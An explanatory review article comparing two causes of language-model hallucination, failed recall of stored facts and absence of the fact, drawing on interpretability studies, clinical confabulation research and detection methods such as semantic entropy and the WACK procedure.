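# Distinguishing corrupted recall from confabulation inside language models

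## What are corrupted recall and confabulation, and how does a language model recall a fact?

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Even without a search engine, a model can answer many factual questions from what it learned in training, but it can also answer others wrongly in the same confident tone. A false statement that a model makes without signalling doubt is called a *hallucination*, whatever its cause.

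A language model asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club may name the wrong band instead of Oasis. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) use this question in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* to show that the mistake has two possible explanations. The model may never have learned where Oasis first played, or it may have learned the fact but failed to recall it. A model can name the right club when asked about Oasis and still name the wrong band when asked about the club.

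*Corrupted recall* means that a model gives a false answer even though it stores the correct one. *Confabulation* means that it gives a false answer and stores no fact that answers the question. Calderon and colleagues instead use the terms recall failures and encoding failures, and *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) uses the labels HK+ and HK−. The word confabulation comes from clinicians, who apply it more broadly, to distorted real memories as well as invented ones.

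In both definitions, a *stored fact* is one that a stated test can draw out of the model without supplying the answer, since nobody can open up a model and find a sentence about Oasis in it. Researchers use different tests. Simhi and colleagues collected six answers to each question, counted the fact as known only if all six were right and as missing only if all six were wrong, and set the rest aside. Calderon and colleagues showed the model the Wikipedia passage leading up to the answer and counted the fact as encoded if more than half of the responses were right. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, require only one correct answer under any rewording, instruction or sampling setting. If a model names Oasis in two tries out of six, the fact counts as stored under Kim's test but is left out of Simhi's sample.

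Kim and colleagues point out that trying more rewordings can turn an apparent confabulation into corrupted recall but never the reverse, because later wrong answers don't cancel an earlier right one. Their count of confabulations is therefore an upper bound. A confabulation can also be mistaken for corrupted recall, since a model that stores nothing will sometimes guess correctly when a question has only a few plausible answers. The definitions also count learned falsehoods, such as a popular myth absorbed in training, as confabulation unless the model stores the truth as well, though "making it up" is a poor description of them.

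The two errors call for different remedies. Simhi and colleagues argue that a model that lacks the fact should consult an outside source or decline to answer. When the model holds the fact, a better prompt or a change to its internal computation may bring it out. Calderon and colleagues hold that developers should address missing facts with more training data or a bigger model, and facts the model has encoded but can't recall with better post-training. They report that more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors on their Wikipedia questions involved facts it had encoded.

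Accuracy scores don't show which remedy a model needs. Accuracy is the share of questions that a model gets right, so an error counts the same whether the model lacks the fact or fails to recall it. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists a best accuracy of 67%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but that figure doesn't show how many of the remaining answers were stored in the model. Changing the scoring rule doesn't fix this. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* proposes penalising confident errors more heavily than expressions of uncertainty. That would reward a model for admitting ignorance, but corrupted recall and confabulation would still receive the same penalty.

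*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that a model's accuracy on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, fell from 65% to 44% after one round of *fine-tuning*, or further training on a narrower set of examples. But its scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady or rose slightly, which suggests that the model had lost some of its ability to produce facts rather than the facts themselves. This evidence is not conclusive, because the multiple-choice tests ask different questions from TriviaQA.

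### How a model produces the next word

A model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which has about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The program picks one, often the most probable, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion of them. Training runs huge amounts of text through the model and changes the parameters slightly so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. The model has no separate table of facts, so anything it stores about Oasis is in its parameters.

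This procedure always produces a most probable token and has no "not found" result, so a model that has learned nothing about the Boardwalk will still name a band unless training has made "I don't know" more probable. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that next-word training by itself creates statistical pressure towards hallucination, and that scoring models on accuracy then rewards guessing. The most probable answer can also be wrong even when the model is able to produce the correct one. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes correct answers far down in the low-probability tail of a model's predictions, which can occasionally be found by drawing many samples but are missed by anyone who looks only at the most probable answer.

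Between input and output the model works on lists of numbers. It turns each token into such a list and passes it up through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2. The list at a given layer and word position is a *hidden state*. Each layer updates it by addition:

new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

*Attention* brings in information from earlier positions in the text through separate units called attention heads. The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) processes each position on its own. So the word "Boardwalk" in the middle of a question can affect the answer only if attention carries information from that word to later positions.

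### The three steps of factual recall

The standard account of recall comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). They traced how GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model four times as large, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". In this example, the *subject* is Beats Music, the *relation* is "is owned by", and the *attribute* the model has to supply is Apple. They used about 1,200 sentences for each model.

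In the early layers, the model enriches the subject by adding related information to the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name. Geva and colleagues converted that state into a ranking of vocabulary tokens. For "Iron Man", at layer 40 of GPT-2, the top tokens included Marvel, Ultron, Avenger and Stark. They also checked the top 50 tokens against Wikipedia paragraphs about each subject, and in the later layers close to half of them matched. The MLPs add most of this information. Zeroing the output of the early MLPs reduced the share of matching tokens by about 88%, whereas zeroing attention reduced it by less than 30%.

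In the middle layers, attention carries information to the last position, where the model produces the next word. Information about the relation arrives before information about the subject. Geva and colleagues established this order by blocking the last position from attending to one group of words at a time, over a few neighbouring layers. Blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect occurred in earlier layers.

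In the upper layers, the model extracts the attribute. The enriched state for Beats Music holds a lot of information besides the company's owner, and the relation determines which part is extracted. The eventual answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own hidden state, but for 68% of the sentences it was the top token in at least one layer's attention output to the last position. For 31%, it was the top token in at least one layer's MLP output, so attention is the main mechanism but not the only one. The boundary between carrying and extracting is also somewhat artificial. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists them as separate stages, in the middle and upper layers, but in the original experiments attention heads do both.

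Newer models broadly fit this outline, but the details are less clear-cut. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for a minimal set of layers that the subject's state must pass through before Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B can answer correctly. These sets ended early, on average around layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen, but nearly always contained more than one layer. In about 80% of cases, they also found a different set, usually deeper, that could do the same job. It remains unclear whether a model ever uses these alternatives without intervention. Still, there seems to be no single location a researcher could check to establish that a fact is missing.

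Model families also differ in which components they use to recall facts. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, confirmed the role of early MLPs in GPT and Llama models, but found that the earliest attention layers contribute more in models based on Qwen. Their evidence is somewhat mixed, because one of their interventions did not show the effect and they relied on a more forceful one that did.

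Some facts change with time, so a model must also use the date to choose between answers. Cristiano Ronaldo, for example, played for Real Madrid in 2010 and for Juventus in 2020. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, found that the year affects the choice by two routes in all four models they examined. It alters the subject's hidden state in the early-to-middle layers, and from the middle layers on, information about the year also reaches the last position directly. A model that picked Juventus for 2010 would be a clear case of corrupted recall, because it would have the right club stored as well as the wrong one.

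But that case is hypothetical, because Niwa and colleagues, like Geva, Hochman and Choe before them, analysed only prompts that the model completed correctly, so the three steps describe only successful recall. The two errors might be failures at different steps. In confabulation, the early layers would have nothing relevant to add to the subject, while in corrupted recall the attribute would be available but fail to come out at the end. Testing this idea requires tools for reading and changing hidden states.

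### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states to predict some property. To build one that predicts errors, they might ask a model a thousand questions, save the hidden state at the last token of each question, and mark each answer right or wrong. A linear probe learns one weight for each number in the hidden state, so that the weighted sum is high before wrong answers and low before right ones. Researchers then test the probe on new questions. Simhi and colleagues trained classifiers of this kind to sort correct answers, HK+ errors and HK− errors. A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains information about the property, but not that the model uses that information. The probe may also have learned to detect something that tends to accompany errors, such as an obscure name in the question.

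Researchers usually grade such detectors by *AUROC*, the chance that the detector scores a random error above a random correct answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose a probe scores two errors at 0.9 and 0.4, and two correct answers at 0.5 and 0.2. The error scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends heavily on which errors are tested. On a Llama model, Cheang and colleagues found that existing detection methods reached 0.86 to 0.93 for hallucinations that depended little on the subject of the question. The same methods reached only 0.48 to 0.69 for hallucinations that came from a strong association with the subject, such as placing Barack Obama's birth in Chicago.

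A probe needs someone to decide in advance what to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* does not. It is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few *features*, directions in the hidden states that often have a recognisable meaning. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, give the reconstruction in a form that amounts to this:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ + b

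Here x is the hidden state, each d is a direction from a large learned dictionary, each a is the strength of that feature in this particular state, and b is a constant offset. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of a's that are not zero)

where x̂ is the reconstructed state. The first term penalises inaccuracy, the second penalises the use of many features, and λ sets the balance between them. For the hidden state at "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan", the result might be 6 times a basketball direction plus 3 times a familiar-name direction, with zeros almost everywhere else.

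Those numbers are invented, but the familiar-name direction is real. In Google's Gemma 2 models, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that is active on names such as Michael Jordan and *12 Angry Men*, and another that is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The first is a *known-entity feature*, which is active when the model recognises a name as one it can recall facts about. Researchers choose such labels by looking at the texts on which a feature is active, so a label can be wrong.

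*Steering* means adding a direction to a hidden state, or removing it, to see how the output changes:

x_new = x + αd

The number α sets how strongly the direction is added. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, and the model declined to answer. When they added the known-entity direction to the hidden states from the end of the name onwards, the model hallucinated an answer. This is causal evidence, which a probe cannot provide. However, the added vector was roughly twice the size of the hidden state, so the experiment shows that the feature can cause the model to invent an answer, but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

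## What do clinicians mean by confabulation?

Clinical confabulation is a false memory that a patient reports without meaning to deceive. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, also include actions, such as setting off for a job the patient no longer has. Doctors were already describing confabulation in the nineteenth century. The classic cause is Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder caused by a lack of vitamin B1, often after long-term alcohol abuse. Burst aneurysms, head injuries, encephalitis and dementia can also cause confabulation, and the damage may be in any of more than 20 brain areas.

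*Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on everyday confabulation, gives the example of Henry, who has damage to the front of his brain. Henry correctly says that he is married and has four children, but he says he has been married for four months, when it has been 30 years. When someone asks how he could have four children after four months, he says that they were adopted, which is also false. He gives both false answers sincerely. The first is a primary confabulation, and the second, which he gives to defend the first, is a secondary confabulation.

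Most confabulations are plausible, so a listener who doesn't know the patient's life can't spot them. Dalla Barba and La Corte describe a patient, MG, who told a radiologist that he had come to the hospital to accompany a friend to the neurology department. MG said that the friend's neurologist had noticed that MG had problems too and had sent him for a scan. The friend did not exist, but the radiologist suspected nothing.

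### How clinicians classify confabulations

In 1987, the neuropsychiatrist Michael Kopelman proposed an influential distinction between provoked and spontaneous confabulations. Provoked confabulations are answers to direct questions, and Kopelman saw them as a normal response to a faulty memory. Spontaneous ones come without prompting, and he attributed them to frontal damage on top of amnesia. A patient can have one kind without the other. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* (Belli, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2020) describes a man with Alzheimer's disease who told his doctors that his wife gave him sleeping pills every night so that she could see her lover, but who answered all 165 questions of a standard confabulation test correctly.

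The neurologist Armin Schnider distinguishes four forms:

- *Intrusions* are false details that slip in when a patient tries to recall a story or word list in a memory test.
- *Momentary confabulations* are false statements in conversation, usually plausible ones. Henry's answers are of this kind.
- *Fantastic confabulations* have no basis in reality and make no sense.
- *Behaviourally spontaneous confabulations* are ones that patients act on. These patients are also amnesic and disoriented.

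Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, gives the example of a retired psychiatrist in hospital after a burst aneurysm. She was convinced that she worked there and kept leaving her therapy sessions to see patients.

### Do patients fill gaps in their memory?

The oldest explanation of confabulation is that patients make things up to cover gaps in their memory and avoid embarrassment. The 1994 edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual still linked confabulation to imaginary events that fill such gaps. If this explanation were right, patients should confabulate wherever their memory fails.

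The Confabulation Battery, which Belli and colleagues used, tests this directly. It has 15 questions in each of 11 areas, including the patient's own past, plans for tomorrow, the meanings of words and famous events. Two of the areas consist of questions that nobody could be expected to answer, such as "What did you do on March 13, 1985?" and "What did Marilyn Monroe's father do?" The right response is "I don't know". Dalla Barba and La Corte report from several studies that confabulating patients usually give that response, as do healthy people and other amnesic patients. Both patients whom Belli and colleagues describe responded correctly to all 30 of these questions, although one confabulated on five others.

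*Do you remember what you did on March 13, 1985?* describes an exception, a patient called LM whose confabulations did extend to such remote dates and details. *A longitudinal study of confabulation* (2016), by Dalla Barba, Brazzarola and colleagues, tested 13 severe confabulators. Unanswerable questions drew more confabulations than questions about word meanings, but fewer than questions about events in the patient's own life. So a gap in memory is not enough to produce a confabulation, but gaps may still play a part. Patients may realise that nobody remembers an ordinary day decades ago, but feel that they should be able to say what they had for dinner last night.

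A milder version of the theory is that wishful thinking shapes the content of confabulations, since many describe something better than the patient's real situation. That probably happens in some cases, but patients also produce bleak confabulations.

### Rival explanations

Another family of theories treats confabulations as real memories placed in the wrong context. Dalla Barba and La Corte argue that patients mistake routines for single events. Someone who can't retrieve what happened yesterday instead retrieves what usually happens, and experiences it as a memory of yesterday. In an experiment they describe, participants studied some items once and others four times. Confabulating patients tended to treat the repeated items as ones they had seen only once, while amnesic patients who didn't confabulate didn't make this mistake.

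The content of confabulations fits this account fairly well. Dalla Barba and colleagues sorted the 471 confabulations that their 13 patients produced in a first round of testing. On average, 37% were habits reported as specific events, and 19% were true events or facts put in the wrong time or place. Another 18% were confusions with a related memory or between family members. Only 18% were fabrications, meaning plausible memories with no recognisable link to anything real, and bizarre stories were very rare. A second round, about a year later on average, gave nearly the same proportions. But the theory is less able to explain MG's non-existent friend, who was not part of any routine. Dalla Barba and La Corte suggest that when no habit fits, patients infer the most plausible explanation of their situation, which is close to reintroducing gap-filling.

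Theories of *strategic retrieval* and monitoring attribute confabulation to faults in how patients search their memory and check what they find. Normally, a person searches with some effort and rejects results that don't fit. When this fails, the first association that comes to mind passes as a memory, with a strong "feeling of rightness". Confabulating patients don't sense that something is missing, as a healthy person does with a name on the tip of the tongue. These theories explain well why patients are confident and why the front of the brain is often damaged, but poor frontal function can't be the only cause. Four of the 13 patients in the longitudinal study did badly on a test of frontal abilities, and none of them confabulated more than the others. In another study, a confabulating patient was as bad at telling real events from imagined ones as patients with frontal damage who didn't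 confabulate.

Schnider's own, more specific theory is that the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, filters out memories that don't relate to the present before the person is aware of their content. His main evidence is a picture task. Participants watch a long series of pictures and indicate when one repeats. They then see the same pictures in a second run and must respond only to repeats within that run. Every picture now looks familiar, so participants can't rely on familiarity. Healthy people manage this easily and other amnesic patients do no worse than on the first run, but patients who act on their confabulations make many more false identifications. As individual patients regained the ability to do the task, they also stopped confabulating.

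Recordings of healthy people's brain activity showed a distinctive response 200 to 300 milliseconds after they saw pictures that were familiar but new to the second run. This response came before the signals that Schnider associates with recognition. Dalla Barba and La Corte object that nobody could verify a memory of last night's dinner so quickly, but Schnider's filter doesn't verify what a memory contains, which weakens the objection. Their stronger objection is that the task separates pictures by up to an hour, while patients confuse the present with habits from years ago. The best evidence for the theory also comes from patients who act on their confabulations, and it is less clear that the theory explains an isolated wrong answer like Henry's.

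These theories differ on the mechanism, but most assume that confabulations contain genuine memories. In the longitudinal study, habits, misplaced events and confusions made up about three quarters of the confabulations. Only the fabrications closely resemble confabulation in a language model. The AI usage is therefore narrower than the clinical one and partly reverses it, since much of what clinicians call confabulation is closer to corrupted recall. The match with corrupted recall isn't exact, because a patient who reports an old routine as yesterday's events may have no memory of yesterday.

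### Remembering as a causal link

Philosophers have tried to define confabulation without settling which brain mechanism causes it. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, argues that falsity can't be the defining feature, because a confabulation can be true by luck. A patient who has lost access to his own age might make up a number and get it right. A lack of good evidence isn't enough to define confabulation either. Suppose Jill learned that John F. Kennedy was assassinated in 1963, and friends then trick her with convincing evidence for 1964. If she still believes it was 1963, Bernecker holds that she remembers the date, even though her belief is no longer justified.

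What separates remembering from confabulating, on his view, is a causal link to the person's earlier experience or knowledge. Genuine memory has to pass a counterfactual test:

had the past representation been different, the present one would have been different to match

Bernecker illustrates this with Jane, whose depression makes her seem to remember everyone she meets as unfriendly. She meets Jennifer, who really is unfriendly, and later seems to remember her that way. Her belief is true, and the meeting helped cause it, but she would have believed the same thing if Jennifer had been kind. So Jane doesn't remember Jennifer's unfriendliness. Likewise, a model that named London as the birthplace of every British musician would sometimes be right without recalling anything.

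The link can be missing because there is no earlier representation or because the connection to it has been cut. Bernecker calls both cases confabulation. In a language model, a false answer would be confabulation in the first case and corrupted recall in the second, so his theory separates both errors from remembering but not from each other.

The philosopher Kourken Michaelian objects that the theory also fails to separate confabulating from ordinary misremembering. Bernecker replies that misremembering comes from a generally reliable process, and that people who misremember usually drop the claim when they see contrary evidence. In replying this way, he borrows from the reliability account he set out to replace. He also acknowledges that the theory is hard to test in practice, since nobody can rerun a patient's past with a different event in it. He suggests that experiments which change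 a cause and observe the effect could test the link indirectly.

### A treatment trial

If confabulating patients have lost the ability to check their memories, a few weeks of practice should not restore it. Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, compared 10 treated patients with 10 on a waiting list. All 20 had been confabulating for at least three months, mostly after strokes, head injuries or aneurysms, and all acted on their confabulations.

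Treatment consisted of nine sessions over three weeks. In each session, patients studied 12 items, such as pictures, news stories or photographs from their own lives, and tried to recall them immediately and again 10 minutes later. The therapist then went through every error and showed the original items again, so that patients had no reason to doubt the correction. She also told them it was better not to answer than to guess. The researchers measured the results with different items and without feedback.

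| Average number of responses | Confabulations | Correct answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated patients, before | 30.0 | 22.0 | 26.3 |
| Treated patients, after | 8.1 | 42.6 | 22.3 |
| Waiting list, before | 29.9 | 20.9 | 29.5 |
| Waiting list, after three weeks | 35.5 | 22.0 | 19.2 |

Treated patients gave nearly twice as many correct answers as before and declined to answer about as often, so they didn't improve by declining more questions. Five patients from the waiting list later had the treatment and averaged 11.0 confabulations afterwards. Relatives also reported fewer arguments and less need for supervision at home.

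Triviño and colleagues conclude that confabulation stems from a fault early in retrieval. When a healthy person answers a question, several memories may compete, and the resulting uncertainty triggers a more careful check. In confabulating patients, they suggest, one memory wins without competition, so the ability to check is intact but nothing triggers it. The patients' quick improvement with treatment would be hard to explain if the brain injury had destroyed their ability to check. After treatment, they were also less certain about the few confabulations they still produced.

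But the treatment trained attention, memory search and checking together, so we can't tell from its success which of them was at fault. Patients may have given more correct answers because they paid closer attention when studying the items, in which case the treatment improved what they stored as well as what they retrieved. The trial was also small and not randomised, and the therapist knew who was in which group. The claim that the benefit lasted is based on three patients at three months, one at nine months and one at 18 months.

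Some of the baseline scores suggest that patients stored more than they could recall. After a delay, they recalled only one or two words on average from a list of 16, but they recognised about 12 when the listed words were mixed with others. But they also wrongly "recognised" about 11 words that were not on the list, so many of their correct responses may have come from a tendency to say yes.

### How far does the comparison with models hold?

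Patients and models resemble each other outwardly in that both produce plausible falsehoods, apparently without intending to deceive, and a listener often needs outside information to notice. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, give three reasons why people now often prefer that word to "hallucination" for language models. It doesn't suggest that a model perceives anything, it is less stigmatising for people with mental illness, and it also applies to healthy people, who embellish stories without meaning to. These are decent reasons for choosing a word, but they don't show whether the mechanism is the same, and Sui and colleagues call both terms anthropomorphising.

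They go further and argue that models' false statements reflect a human impulse to tell stories. Using a classifier trained to recognise stories, they found that false responses scored higher for story-like qualities than true ones in three datasets. In one of them, false responses averaged 0.620 and true ones 0.518, but people, not models, wrote those responses. In the only dataset where a model produced all the false responses, the averages were much closer, at 0.655 for false responses and 0.638 for true ones.

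*The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV* (2026) claims that the parallel between Korsakoff patients and language models is formal rather than metaphorical. It describes the patients' confabulation as gap-filling caused by damage to the hippocampus, a structure essential for forming new memories. The patients' answers to unanswerable questions are evidence against gap-filling, and the classic damage in Korsakoff's syndrome is in the mammillary bodies and thalamus, not the hippocampus. Dalla Barba and La Corte argue that patients need at least part of the hippocampus to confabulate, and that those who lose it completely on both sides become amnesic but don't confabulate. Schnider disputes this, citing confabulating patients with extensive hippocampal damage, but he still locates the critical damage in or around the orbitofrontal cortex, so neither account supports hippocampal damage as the cause.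 The 2026 paper also claims that patients and models have no internal means of catching their fabrications, which is hard to reconcile with patients who began to doubt theirs after nine sessions.

*Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024) compares provoked confabulation with prompts that refer a model to a nonexistent section of text. It suggests that the model may "honestly believe" in the section, but a model can go along with a false instruction without believing anything. The falsehood also comes from the prompt, so a closer human parallel would be suggestibility, where leading questions plant a false memory.

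*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) uses "confabulation" in yet another sense. To build a set of 212 false answers for testing error detectors, Marín had a healthy non-expert answer questions without knowing the answers, and called the method provoked confabulation. The volunteer knew they were guessing, whereas confabulating patients believe what they say. Patients also tend to say "I don't know" when a question is plainly unanswerable, and in that respect they are more like a model that declines to discuss a nonexistent basketball player than like Marín's volunteer.

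The comparison is weakest on factual questions, where researchers use it most often. Patients in the longitudinal study confabulated significantly more about their own past, present and future than about general knowledge. Trivia questions test models on the kind of information these patients tend to retain, and a model has no lifetime of personal experiences to confuse. The best parallel may be between a patient who says he went to work yesterday and a model that gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace. Both replace a particular fact with a familiar association, and only a separate test can show whether the right answer is still stored.

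## Can asking again show whether the model has the answer?

The easiest way to look for a stored fact is to ask for it more than once, which requires no access to the model's hidden states. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a model asked about the Boardwalk club may name one band on the first try and another on the second. Researchers can learn different things from these answers depending on whether they only measure how much the answers vary or also check whether any of them is right.

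### Measuring how much the answers vary

The best-known measure of variation comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They reasoned that a model that makes up an answer will probably make up a different one next time. Counting distinct answers would exaggerate the variation, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ only in wording. So a second language model first compares the answers, and those that imply each other in the context of the question go into the same group. *Semantic entropy* measures how widely the answers spread over these groups:

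semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers in group c, and the sum runs over all the groups. The full version weights each answer by the probability that the model assigned to it, but plain shares work about as well. Suppose a model answers the Boardwalk question ten times and names Oasis six times, the Stone Roses three times and Happy Mondays once. The semantic entropy is

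−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90

Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and ten with all different meanings give about 2.30. A high value is a warning that the model's answer may be wrong.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on six open models and five sets of questions, including trivia, biology and school maths. The average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without the grouping step and 0.70 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. The grouping sometimes goes wrong. When a model dated the launch of BSkyB's digital service to 1998 in one answer and to 1 October 1998 in others, the method treated these as different meanings and wrongly flagged a confabulation.

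These scores show how well semantic entropy predicts wrong answers, but not why those answers are wrong. Farquhar and colleagues call the errors it catches confabulations, meaning wrong and arbitrary answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post from their Oxford research group, OATML, describes getting a different answer when asking again as a key test. This definition concerns how a model behaves, regardless of what it stores.

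But the paper also attributes these errors to a lack of knowledge, which doesn't fit its opening example. When asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes correctly names the mutation KRAS G12C and sometimes names a similar one, KRAS G12D. Unless the correct answers are lucky guesses between the two, the model stores the fact and the wrong answers are corrupted recall. Another of the paper's examples looks much more like a lack of knowledge. When asked what the protein STARD10 does, LLaMA 2 gave four different answers, involving a growth pathway, cell movement, the shuffling of genes and the breakdown of fats. Only the last came close, since the protein transports fats.

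Semantic entropy can't separate these cases, because the formula doesn't depend on which group of answers is correct. If the six answers in the worked example had named the Smiths instead of Oasis, the model would never have been right, but the entropy would still be 0.90. A later paper, *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, nevertheless defines confabulation as answering without sufficient knowledge and treats incompatible answers to the same question as a sign of it.

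### Errors that don't vary

Semantic entropy also misses errors that the model makes consistently, as Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024). OATML lists false facts learned in training among the cases the method misses.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy detected errors that varied with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but self-consistent errors with only 0.36 to 0.54. It can do worse than guessing because a self-consistent error has an entropy of about zero almost by definition, while some correct answers vary a little and so score higher.

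Such errors can make up a large share of the total. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports that, depending on the dataset, 39% to 99% of the queries on which a model hallucinated produced a single group of answers, and so a semantic entropy of exactly zero. The highest figure is for financial summaries, which don't test recall. In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy was the most useful single signal of error but reached an AUROC of only 0.595 on its own. Larger models may not avoid these errors. Tan and colleagues compared models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones.

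A model can keep giving the same wrong answer without having learned a falsehood. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, took questions that models could answer correctly every time and changed the prompt slightly, for example by adding a child's request for help with a school project. They measured how certain the models were of the resulting wrong answers, using semantic entropy and two measures based on token probabilities. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were on the "certain" side.

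These errors recurred across prompts more often than chance would predict. When Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues compared two altered prompts on TriviaQA, a Llama model's high-certainty errors overlapped by 17%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen errors, when certainty was measured by semantic entropy. So a model that stores a fact can still vary its answers about it or consistently give a wrong one. Variation helps in deciding whether to trust an answer, but it doesn't show whether an error is corrupted recall or confabulation.

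### Counting right answers

Comparing the answers with the truth gives more information. Calderon and colleagues point out that a researcher who relies on a single response may misclassify a fact by chance. With several responses, the researcher can distinguish facts that a model produces at least once from facts that it produces every time.

The 2024 study by Simhi and colleagues uses the stricter standard in a procedure called WACK, for "Wrong Answers despite having Correct Knowledge". The model answers each question six times, after seeing three solved examples. The first answer is *greedy*, meaning the model always picks the most probable token. The other five are sampled at a *temperature* of 0.5, which allows some randomness but still favours probable tokens. An answer counts as right if the reference answer appears in its first five tokens. Llama 3.1 8B was right all six times on 15,829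 TriviaQA questions and never right on 7,356. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, it was right all six times on 7,038 and never right on 14,739.

A question that the model always answers correctly provides no error to study, so the next step is to provoke one. Simhi and colleagues asked the known questions again with four altered prompts:

- *Truthful* prompts simply ask for accurate answers.
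- *Persona* prompts ask for help in the voice of a character, such as a nervous grandmother.
- *Alice-Bob* prompts contain typos and describe a weak student who only needs to pass a test.
- *Snowballing* prompts begin with three wrong answers to other questions, such as Berlin for the capital of France.

Any wrong answer to a known question then counts as corrupted recall. Even asking the model to be accurate produced some of these errors. Llama correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under the plain prompt, but answered the Arctic fox when the prompt asked it to be truthful.

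Simhi and colleagues then tested whether the same remedy works for both kinds of error by adding an instruction to answer factually and precisely, regardless of any problems in the text. They used samples of up to 500 errors of each kind. The ranges below cover Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

| Altered prompt | Known TriviaQA questions answered wrongly | Known Natural Questions answered wrongly | Errors on known facts repaired | Errors on unknown facts repaired |
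|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% | 17–34% | 1.6–2.4% |
| Persona | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% | 21–35% | 1.6–3.2% |
| Alice-Bob | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% | 17–28% | 0.8–2.4% |
| Snowballing | 10.6–18.3% | 15.7–23.5% | 9–51% | 1.2–2.8% |

The instruction repaired many more errors on known facts than on unknown ones in every combination of model, dataset and prompt. Simhi and colleagues attribute the few repairs on unknown facts to mislabelled questions. The size of the effect depends on the instruction's wording, although they say the exact wording isn't crucial. With a near-synonym, the repair rate for Mistral's snowballing errors fell from about 50% to 16–18%, though the contrast between the two kinds of error remained.

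The contrast is also partly built into the labels. The model always answers known questions correctly under a plain prompt, so the instruction only has to undo the effect of the altered prompt, whereas the model has already failed each unknown question six times. Still, the labels did predict which errors a simple instruction could fix, which is what a developer would want from them. But the instruction left most errors on known facts uncorrected, so a failed repair is weak evidence that the model lacks the fact.

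### What WACK leaves out

The error rates of 4% to 24% don't estimate how often corrupted recall happens in ordinary use, because WACK labels errors as corrupted recall only when an altered prompt induced them. If a model always names the wrong band when asked about the Boardwalk, WACK records the fact as missing, even if it correctly answers where Oasis first played.

The rates also depend on the prompts. Different altered prompts made the same model fail on different questions, and on facts that two models both knew, their errors overlapped by only 10% to 36%. The wording may not fully explain the failures, because the truthful and persona prompts came with one solved example instead of three.

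WACK set aside only about 5% of the 1,000 TriviaQA questions in one trial. The labels were fairly robust. On average, 92% to 94% stayed the same when the researchers changed the temperature, the number of answers or the examples, but agreement fell to about 80% when they removed the examples altogether.

But six answers are too few to find every fact that a model produces only occasionally. *When to Trust Context* (2025) takes 32 samples per question and uses four categories:

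| Category | Share of samples that are correct |
|---|---|
| Highly known | 85% or more |
| Maybe known | 30% to just under 85% |
| Weakly known | above 0% but under 30% |
| Unknown | 0% |

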